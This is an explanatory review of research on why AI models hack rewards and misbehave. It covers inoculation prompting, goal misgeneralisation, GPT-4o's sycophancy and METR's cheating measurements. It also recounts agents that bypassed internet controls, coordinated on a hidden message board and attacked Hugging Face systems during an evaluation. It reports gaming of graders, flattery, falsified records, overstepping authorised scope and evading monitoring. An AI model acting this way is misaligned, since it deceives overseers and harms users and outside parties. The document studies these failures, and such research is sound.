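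The researchers also trained Qwen3-8B-Base with a reward for both good answers and sycophantic ones. Recontextualisation made the model less sycophantic than ordinary training did, and the quality of its answers was about the same.

These results go against the prediction that stronger optimisation of a flawed reward must make behaviour worse. The developer does need some idea of the flaw, though a vague one can be enough. In a test with easily gamed grading criteria, a general request to overfit to the criteria worked better than naming the particular trick. The swap can also make a model slightly worse at following instructions, perhaps because the model trains on honest answers to requests to lie. Azarbal and colleagues suspect that the benefit may shrink in longer training runs.

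### Telling the model that hacking is acceptable

A developer who can't stop a model from reward hacking may still be able to limit what else it learns. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of reward hacking in production training environments. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) recounts that models which learned to exploit flaws in coding tasks also began to misbehave elsewhere, for example by sabotaging safety research and reasoning about harmful goals. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave much more broadly.

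MacDiarmid and colleagues then added a sentence to the training prompt that described reward hacking as acceptable. The models still hacked, but the misbehaviour did not spread in the same way. This method, called inoculation prompting, was the most reliable of the remedies they tested.

Jose and Stastny repeated the comparison with the open model Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They used 103 programming problems with incorrect tests and a prompt that hinted at ways around them. Some runs also included the sentence "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case", with no change to the reward.

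Afterwards they scored each model on ten measures of misbehaviour, with higher scores meaning worse behaviour. Eight came from simulated conversations in which another model looked for harmful or deceptive behaviour. The other two tested whether the model would blackmail someone to stop a new monitoring system, or frame a colleague to gain influence. Across five runs, models that learned to hack without the inoculating sentence had average scores between 0.25 and 0.36. Models trained with the sentence scored about the same as those that had never learned to hack.

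The flawed reward explains why both groups hacked, but not why only one of them misbehaved more widely. However, the effect may depend on the model or the environment. Jose and Stastny cite a separate replication by Satvik Golechha, Sid Black and Joseph Bloom at the UK AI Security Institute, which found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting.

### Documents without a reward

Text can also change how often a model hacks its rewards, even before the model receives any reward. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic used a language model to write two sets of artificial documents. One set describes Claude as often hacking its rewards, and the other describes it as never doing so and trying to fulfil the user's intent. Both sets discuss reward hacking without demonstrating it.

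The researchers continued the pretraining of several models on one set or the other. They then gave the models tasks that tempted them to cut corners, such as writing a persuasive review of a phone with known faults. In the two most capable models, the rate of hacking changed as follows:

| Model | Before the documents | Claude often hacks | Claude never hacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| XL, the largest of a series of internal models | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
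| Haiku | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |

Results were less consistent in smaller models. One did not hack more after the first set, and another did not hack less after the second. As a side effect, the second set raised the share of the XL model's answers containing reasoning about how to get reward from 0.5% to 2.2%, probably because some of the documents explain that following the user's intent is the best way to maximise reward. The first set raised it to 7.3%.

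The documents described how Claude behaves, and the models became somewhat more like the description. A flawed reward can't explain these changes, because the models had not yet received any reward. The documents also didn't give the models more information about what people want. In the narrow-channel explanation, pretraining text is a source of information about human preferences, but this experiment shows that it can also make a model more likely to ignore those preferences.

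Later, realistic training in being helpful and harmless removed much of the effect. The increase in the most serious behaviour, such as overwriting the tests, disappeared, though small differences in hacking and political sycophancy remained in some cases. In a further experiment, Hu and colleagues first trained models to follow instructions until they showed very little reward-seeking, then rewarded them for hacking in a toy environment. The models trained on text about Claude hacking showed much more reward-seeking afterwards. Hu and colleagues describe this work as preliminary, and they used unusually large amounts of text, 92 million tokens for one set and 150 million for the other.

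Jose and Stastny asked whether documents could replace the inoculating sentence. They trained a model on about 56,000 documents that describe reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour because it helps developers find and fix flaws. The model appeared to accept this, as it spoke favourably of reward hacking, defended that view in debates, and approved more of its own hacks. But after the model learned to hack, its average misbehaviour scores in four runs were between 0.37 and 0.55, worse than in any run without the documents or the sentence.

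This difference is unlikely to be due to chance. There are 126 ways to divide nine runs into groups of five and four, and the real division was the most extreme, which gives p = 1/126, or 0.008. Part of the increase appeared before the model learned to hack, mostly in the test with the monitoring system. The difference remained significant without that test, at p = 0.016.

At about 3 bits per token, these documents' 200 million tokens carry about 600 million bits, while a twenty-token instruction carries about 60. Most of the 600 million bits concern wording or repeat the same point, but the documents did contain the message of the inoculating sentence. If the model had lacked only that message, the documents should have helped.

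Documents did work when they introduced a new association. Jose and Stastny trained a model on about 19,000 documents in which reward hackers judge moral questions by their consequences. Once that model learned to hack, it judged moral questions this way much more often. Neither the documents nor the hacking had this effect alone. Jose and Stastny suggest that pretraining had already linked reward hacking to bad character, and that the documents meant to break this link were too weak. They tested only one model and one environment, and larger or more specific sets of documents might work better.

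### Correct rewards and the wrong goal

The earliest experimental evidence that a correct reward can teach the wrong goal comes from small agents that play computer games. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to run through levels full of obstacles and collect a coin. Its only reward was 10 points for the coin, which was always at the right-hand end during training. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully but usually ran past the coin to the end.

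The reward was correct, but in training, an agent that aimed for the coin would earn the same reward as one that headed right. The business-plan comments that all opened with praise had the same problem. The researchers used a similar remedy. When they placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, the agent became much more likely to go for it.

Sometimes even a person couldn't tell from the training what the goal is. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, and nothing in training showed whether colour or shape mattered. When they then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem 89% of the time.

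In a third game, the agent earned points only for opening chests, each of which required a key. In training, there were twice as many chests as keys, so it was always worth picking up another key. When there were twice as many keys as chests, the agent still tended to collect all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although this gained it nothing.

An agent can learn the wrong goal even if its training contains the information it needs. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that earned points for apples and lost them when monsters caught it. Shields protected it from monsters but earned nothing. In training games of 25 steps, monsters were nearly always around, so collecting shields made sense. In games of 200 steps, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields it no longer needed. Its training did distinguish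 the two goals, since it had earned points for apples and never for shields. But preferring shields had worked well enough that training did not correct it. An agent trained on games of 100 steps learned to switch to apples once the monsters were gone.

In another of their examples, an agent learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. The researchers then replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent kept following, even though it could observe that it was losing points. Seeing the points at that stage did not help, because the agent had learned to imitate its partner rather than use the points to find the right order.

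Shah and colleagues also found the problem in a language model that was not trained with reinforcement learning. They showed DeepMind's Gopher ten worked examples of sums with two unknowns, in which the assistant asked for each missing value. When they gave it 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" before answering. They had instructed it in the prompt to give the answer once it knew all the values, but it had learned from the examples to ask at least one question first.

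Later work has found the same failure in newer settings. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) checked whether agents that missed the real goal in maze tasks were incompetent, and found that they could still reach the wrong goal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists goal misgeneralisation and badly specified goals as separate ways for misalignment to arise.

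The closest equivalent in language models is an experiment by Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*. They turned 1,266 school maths problems into multiple-choice questions and trained models with a reward for choosing the right option. They shuffled the options for one group of models and always put the right answer at A for the other. The letter of the right answer carries two bits of information if all four positions are equally likely, but none if it is always A, in which case a model can get the full reward without reading the question.

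On new questions with shuffled options, Llama 3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 82% to 31%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. It chose A 94% of the time, up from 26%. But the larger Qwen2.5 models remained accurate under the same reward, so the training data alone did not determine which goal a model learned.

Many models still worked out the right answer before choosing the wrong letter. Another language model judged the reasoning and found this in 66% of Qwen2.5-3B's answers, compared with 6% after training on shuffled options. A stricter check, which looked only at the final number in the reasoning, found it in 19% of answers, compared with none after training on shuffled options. Both results fit the third possibility, in which a model can identify the right answer but fail to act on it.

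The habit of choosing A also spread to other subjects. Mishra and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-1.5B a choice between a harmful option and honest work. It picked the harmful option 84% of the time when that option was labeled A and never when it was labeled B. Its choice depended only on position, so the model had not become more malicious. Another 200 training steps with shuffled options removed the habit in some models but not others.

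### Why a sentence changes what a model learns

The experiments with prompts have two plausible interpretations. A sentence in the prompt may give the model information that the reward lacks, such as that hacking is permitted in this one environment and that the developer still wants honesty elsewhere. That would support the narrow-channel explanation, because a few dozen bits would have fixed what thousands of rewards could not. Or the sentence may change which disposition the reward strengthens, whether or not the model learns anything about what people want.

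*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) gives a mathematical account of the second reading. If developers train on the same answers but add a prompt that asks for the unwanted behaviour, the reward that remains for the model to learn from is

r(x) − β · log(p_start(x with the prompt) / p_start(x without it))

The last term is large for answers that the prompt already makes likely. Suppose 20% of the starting model's answers contain flattery, compared with 80% of the answers in the training data. To match the data, training must multiply the odds of flattery by 16. If a request to flatter already raises the starting rate to 70%, training needs to multiply the odds by only 1.7. If the request raises the rate to 80%, training doesn't need to change it, and if the request raises it further, training reduces flattery.

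The same account explains why training with perfect labels produced a model that reward hacks. Without the instruction to pass the tests, the model was unlikely to produce the reasoning in the filtered answers, so training had to make that reasoning more common.

The test with easily gamed criteria fits both readings. An irrelevant training prompt did not prevent gaming, and neither did one that discouraged it, so the prompt's meaning matters. This favours the first reading, but meaning also determines which behaviour a prompt makes more likely, so the result fits the second as well. In the lie-detector test, even random instructions sometimes helped, because a mismatch between the two prompts makes the training algorithm update the model more conservatively.

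Other results fit the second reading better. When Azarbal and colleagues used a prompt that discouraged gaming both while the model wrote its answers and while they trained it, gaming still increased. Prompting helped only when the two prompts differed. Deception also fell when the only added instruction was to lie, the opposite of what the developer wanted. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) cites work by Nevan Wichers and colleagues showing that prompts inoculate better if they bring out the unwanted behaviour more strongly, as the formula predicts.

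Inoculated models can also relapse. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that common remedies can leave emergent misalignment that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) finds that a suppressed behaviour returns more strongly when a new prompt puts the model in an internal state like the one it was in during training. This similarity predicted relapses better than similarity in wording did, but the evidence is correlational and covers only two behaviours and one family of models.

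A relapse is consistent with the first reading, because a model that learned "hacking is fine here" should hack again in contexts that seem to match. A better test is whether the model recognises contexts that don't match. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) marks unsafe training examples with an invented word. Prompts that negate the word often still trigger the misbehaviour, which suggests that the model reacts more to the word than to the meaning of the sentence. English synonyms often trigger it too, so the model has learned something broader than a single word. Both effects vary widely in strength between training runs.

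*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) similarly describes inoculation as changing which prompts a model associates with a behaviour. On balance, the second reading is more likely, but no experiment has cleanly separated the two readings, because telling the model that it may hack usually also makes it hack more.

Researchers could use two pairs of sentences to separate the effect of a sentence's meaning from the effect of how much hacking it causes before training. Suppose both sentences in the first pair raise hacking to 40%, but one explains that hacking is allowed because it helps the developer find flaws, and the other tells the model to play a cheat who ignores the developer's wishes. In the second pair, both sentences give the same permission, but one is a passing remark that raises hacking to 10% and the other is a firm request that raises it to 40%. The researchers would train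 a separate model with each sentence under the same flawed reward until all the models hacked equally often, then remove the sentences and measure how far the misbehaviour had spread.

If the sentence works by informing the model, the permission should protect the model better than the role of a cheat, and the firm request and the passing remark should work about equally well. If it works by changing what the reward strengthens, the permission and the role of a cheat should give similar results, and the firm request should protect the model better than the passing remark. Each sentence would need several training runs, because Jose and Stastny's scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.36 under identical conditions.

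## Failures of deployed systems

Companies publish only part of how they train their models, so outsiders have to infer why a real system failed. For each failure, it helps to ask what people wanted, whether anyone had conveyed it to the model, whether the reward favoured something else, and whether the model could state the preference it violated. Some of the failures below happened in ordinary use, and others happened while companies or outside evaluators were testing a model, sometimes one the company never meant to release.

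### The flattery of GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw it on 28 April.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals. These cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's written description of how its models should behave. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

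A small change in the weights of the reward signals can have a large effect. Suppose the primary signal scores a flattering answer one point below an honest one, while the clicks score it two points above. If the clicks have 20% of the weight, the honest answer leads by 0.4 points; at 40%, the flattering answer leads by 0.2. Suppose also that the starting model flatters in 20% of its answers and the KL penalty has strength 0.2. Ideal training then produces flattery in about 3% of answers in the first case and 40% in the second. These numbers are invented because OpenAI did not publish its weights. Outsiders also cannot check its explanation, which is an "early assessment".

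OpenAI's tests before the launch missed the problem. None of the required evaluations tracked sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. But OpenAI judges these tests by clicks, side-by-side preferences and how much people use the model. Users who reward flattery with a thumbs-up during training will also favor it in a test, so the test had the same bias as the training feedback. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because of the positive signals from users. It later called this the wrong decision.

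The flawed-reward explanation fits most of this account. OpenAI had already explicitly discouraged flattery in its Model Spec, but the combined reward favoured it. More clicks of the same kind would only have confirmed that users like agreeable answers.

The narrow-channel explanation also fits, because a click on one answer cannot show whether the praise was good for the user a month later. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's community forum, quotes the company's admission that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. OpenAI's original announcement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, adds that with 500 million people using ChatGPT each week, "a single default can't capture every preference". Some users may want encouragement where others want blunt criticism, and a model trained on everyone's combined clicks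 has to predict which a given user prefers.

People disagree about whether to use thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks at all. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, considers any use of thumbs-up data risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong. OpenAI replies in effect that the signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Both could be right if the company used the clicks to find bad answers for people to examine, instead of training the model to get approval.

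ChatGPT's later habit of mentioning goblins is a simpler case. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review for MIRI, recounts how OpenAI trained a reward model to encourage a "Nerdy" personality. The reward model happened to give higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. The models trained with it learned to mention them, and OpenAI then used some of their answers to train further models, which picked up the habit too. Nobody had wanted this, and a person could have said so in one sentence, but it was hard to notice that the reward favoured goblins.

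### Models that break a rule they have just read

With GPT-4o, users never told the model in so many words that they did not want flattery. METR, an organisation that tests the abilities and risks of AI models, ran a more direct test in 2025. It gave models a task on which they often hacked the reward, and added a sentence to the prompt asking them not to. Rogero reprints the results:

| Added to the prompt | Attempts with reward hacking |
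|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% |
| A request to solve the task the way its designer had in mind | 95% |
| "Please do not cheat" | 80% |
| A request not to hack the reward | 70% |
| An explanation that the work will help research on Alzheimer's disease, and a request to take no shortcuts | 70% |

None of the sentences helped much, and the differences between them may be due to chance. Every figure is a multiple of 5%, as it would be if METR had made 20 attempts with each prompt. In that case, even a gap as large as the one between 70% and 95% would occur by chance about 9% of the time.

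A separate test, *Quickly Assessing Reward Hacking-like Behavior in LLMs*, compared five models from OpenAI and Anthropic in scenarios including one adapted from METR. OpenAI's o3 hacked by far the most, often even when told not to. Another language model judged the results, so some individual verdicts may be wrong.

A narrow channel does not easily explain these results, because the prompt stated the whole rule in four words. A defender of that explanation could reply that the word "cheat" did not convey what the user counts as cheating. There is some support for this. Rogero cites a benchmark by Kunvar Thaman in which 72% of hacking episodes included an explicit justification, and Thaman thinks models often treat an exploit as a legitimate way to solve the problem. But Rogero also reprints reasoning that OpenAI's models wrote during training, and one passage ends with "Let's hack", so that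 model could identify what it was doing as a hack without being told.

OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, came closer to separating the explanations. According to Rogero, they fine-tuned o3 on assumptions about what users, developers and the grading program prefer, then tested what it did when human instructions and the grader conflicted. The model strongly favoured the grader, and more so as training went on. The researchers had supplied information about the user's wishes, so a lack of it cannot easily explain this behaviour. It remains unclear whether the reward taught o3 to put the grader first or o3 failed to adopt the users' wishes despite a correct reward.

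### A score that depends on how cheating counts

METR found the same behaviour on a larger scale when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 to estimate the model's 50% time horizon. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes this as the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. The test uses more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

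METR (2026) counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a strategy that the task forbids. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, for instance, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate therefore depended on what METR did with these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
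|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR considers none of these numbers robust. Leaving out the cheating removed all the data for several of the longest informative tasks, which is why the middle estimate is so uncertain.

A developer who trains a model on similar tasks has to decide, as METR did, how to score cheating. An automatic grader that checks only the final result scores a successful cheat as highly as an honest solution. A grader that could not recognise cheating would have given GPT-5.6 Sol a time horizon about 24 times as long as a grader that could. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI's training rewarded successful cheats in this way on comparable tasks.

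METR thinks the exact wording of the instructions can also affect how often a model cheats, which leaves some room for the narrow-channel explanation. But if missing information were the main cause, cheating should become rarer as models get better at working out what people mean. The evidence that Rogero reviews is mixed. Cursor, a company that makes coding software, found that more capable models generally cheat more, except among OpenAI's GPT models. The benchmark ImpossibleBench also found that more capable models generally cheat more, except among Anthropic's Claude models, while SpecBench found that they cheat less. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of capability, because each company also changes its rewards from one model to the next.

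A model that is caught cheating less often may have learned to avoid detection. For this reason, METR would worry more about a future model that seemed much better behaved than GPT-5.6 Sol. It found Sol's open misbehavior somewhat reassuring, since OpenAI noticed and reported the incidents. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post, but METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result.

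### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were taking ExploitGym, a hacking test in which each agent has to exploit a particular flaw in a program and retrieve hidden data. OpenAI wanted each agent to work alone, without internet access, and to attack only the program it had been given. Instead, agents found a way to communicate, bypassed the controls on their internet access and attacked other companies' systems.

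OpenAI gave outside investigators access to about 1,300 records of what individual agents did, including their written reasoning. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that, in samples of 10 to 30 records, agents often acknowledged that the attack was outside their task, and none concluded that it was intended. One agent wrote: "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." These findings contradict earlier reports that the agents might not have known they were doing anything wrong, such as Fortune's (2026) statement in late July that they may not have considered their work cheating.

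That sentence accurately states the wish the agents were violating. Another agent acknowledged that the attack was out of scope, then continued because its task was impossible and its peers were taking part. A few agents declined to join. The investigators found three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none that tried to.

About 1,200 agents used the unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% took part. But OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and most of those on the board were there because they were already looking for ways to cheat. Because this group was self-selected, the 90% figure does not measure how often the model would attack a company in general.

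Wijk and colleagues had AI agents analyse the records of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. According to this analysis, 97 cited information about the scorer, or access to it, as a reason for joining, and 89 mentioned finding solutions or records of other attempts. Understanding the scorer was the main motive for around 60. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) puts more emphasis on agents looking up solutions. Either way, the agents sought a passing score rather than an honest solution, as the flawed-reward explanation predicts.

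The actual scorer gave the agents no reason to attack anyone, however. They had read that ExploitGym checks whether an agent obtained the hidden data in the intended way, but OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this. Most of the agents already had the correct answer from an earlier cheat and could have passed by submitting it. Days of further effort gained them nothing, so a flaw in the evaluation's own scoring cannot explain the attack.

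A flaw in the earlier training rewards might explain the model's behaviour in the evaluation. OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to the main model involved, an internal research model that it had never intended to release. Complex cheating became more common during the run, and training reinforced it, which OpenAI says may have contributed to the behaviour. OpenAI has not published a direct test, which would remove those rewards and train the model again.

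Even this does not explain why some agents deliberately ended their own attempts, giving up their chance of a good score, to learn something that might help other agents. A model that cared only about its own score would not do this. OpenAI believes that the unauthorised communication began as a side effect of training agents to work in teams, where cooperation is useful. If so, the agents kept cooperating in a situation where this no longer served people, much as the game-playing agent kept running to the right after researchers had moved the coin.

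Some of OpenAI's findings give more support to the view that instructions matter. After the incident, OpenAI built a test to measure how often a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when OpenAI used ChatGPT's normal system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before any request) together with the software that surrounds the model in ordinary use. OpenAI did not have to change the reward or retrain the model. This effect is far larger than that of METR's four-word request not to cheat.

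Many of the agents had already stated the rule they were breaking, so the improvement does not show that they had lacked information. The prompt may instead have brought out behaviour the model had learned for conversations with customers. The surrounding software changed along with the prompt, and OpenAI does not say how much each contributed.

Information did cause trouble in another way, because the agents misjudged who could give them permission. OpenAI describes one agent that stopped because the user had not asked it to attack an outside system. Another agent then wrote "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorisation and carried on. A wider channel would not have helped, because the agent received the message correctly but treated it as permission that only the user could give.

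All of this relies on the agents' written reasoning, which may not be the real cause of what they did. There is some reason to trust it for behaviour this complicated, because a model can hide a simple shortcut more easily than a plan that takes days. METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025) found that when a model needed written reasoning to use a clue, the reasoning almost always contained enough information for an automated monitor to notice.

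A bigger worry is that the investigators had AI agents do most of the analysis, because there was far too much text for three people to read in six days. They mainly used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues warn that they would have struggled to tell if the model had misled them, and they did not have time to check the classification of motives in detail. They also found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the records, though only in small and obvious tests.

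### Requests that leave something out

The agents on the message board had mostly been given tasks that they could not solve. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by an OpenAI model before the incident. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. Some of the unsolved tasks may have had no solution. OpenAI's preference for such cases is clear in hindsight, because it now says that an agent with a broken or impossible task should ask for clarification or stop safely.

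OpenAI is therefore expanding its use of graders that reward agents for doing so. Suppose a grader gives 1 point for a solution, nothing for a failure, and s points for stopping. An agent that expects to succeed with probability p maximizes its expected reward by stopping whenever p is below s. If s is zero, the agent never gains by stopping. If s is 0.5, it does best to abandon every task that it expects to have less than an even chance of solving, including many that it could have solved. And if it expects a cheat to work 80% of the time, it still gets more reward on average by cheating than by stopping.

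A better grader would reward stopping only when the task was impossible. But then somebody has to know which tasks are impossible, and even the designers of a test as hard as ExploitGym may not know. Here the developer cannot write the right reward because they lack information about the tasks, rather than about anyone's preferences.

Ordinary requests also often leave out preferences, and this kind of failure fits the narrow-channel explanation best. Suppose a business owner asks for comments on a plan without saying whether they should be short or long, and the assistant thinks either is equally likely. If a wrong guess wastes ten minutes and a question takes one, the assistant should ask, because guessing would waste five minutes on average. If it is already 95% sure, guessing would waste only half a minute on average, and the question would be a nuisance. With these times, asking is worthwhile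 whenever the chance of a wrong guess is above 10%.

A one-word reply from the owner would supply the missing bit without any change to the reward, but a model may not have learned to ask. If its training scored only finished answers, a question would have earned nothing and a guess with even odds would have earned half a point on average, so the model would guess every time. The immediate cause of the failure would be an incomplete request, but the reward would explain why the assistant didn't ask for the missing information.

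It can also be unclear whether a model has cheated or misunderstood an incomplete request. Cursor had another model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a coding benchmark, and Rogero reports that 63% of the successful ones retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. This makes the benchmark invalid as a test of the model's ability, but a programmer who just wants a bug fixed might be happy with the result. The request is ambiguous unless the instructions specify its purpose, and a sentence forbidding the model to look up the answer could be enough to resolve this.

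Misunderstandings like these seldom become public, so published cases will make missing information look rarer than it is. A user who gets comments of the wrong length asks again and forgets about it, whereas OpenAI and outside investigators wrote long reports about a single break-in.

Samples of ordinary use avoid some of this bias. Transluce, a research organisation, examined transcripts of real coding sessions for false claims of success and attempts to weaken monitoring or review. Rogero reports that Transluce found high rates of both and rated nearly 2% of the transcripts as severe. But the study looked only for misconduct, so its figures exclude cases where an assistant honestly did its best with a vague request and produced the wrong thing.
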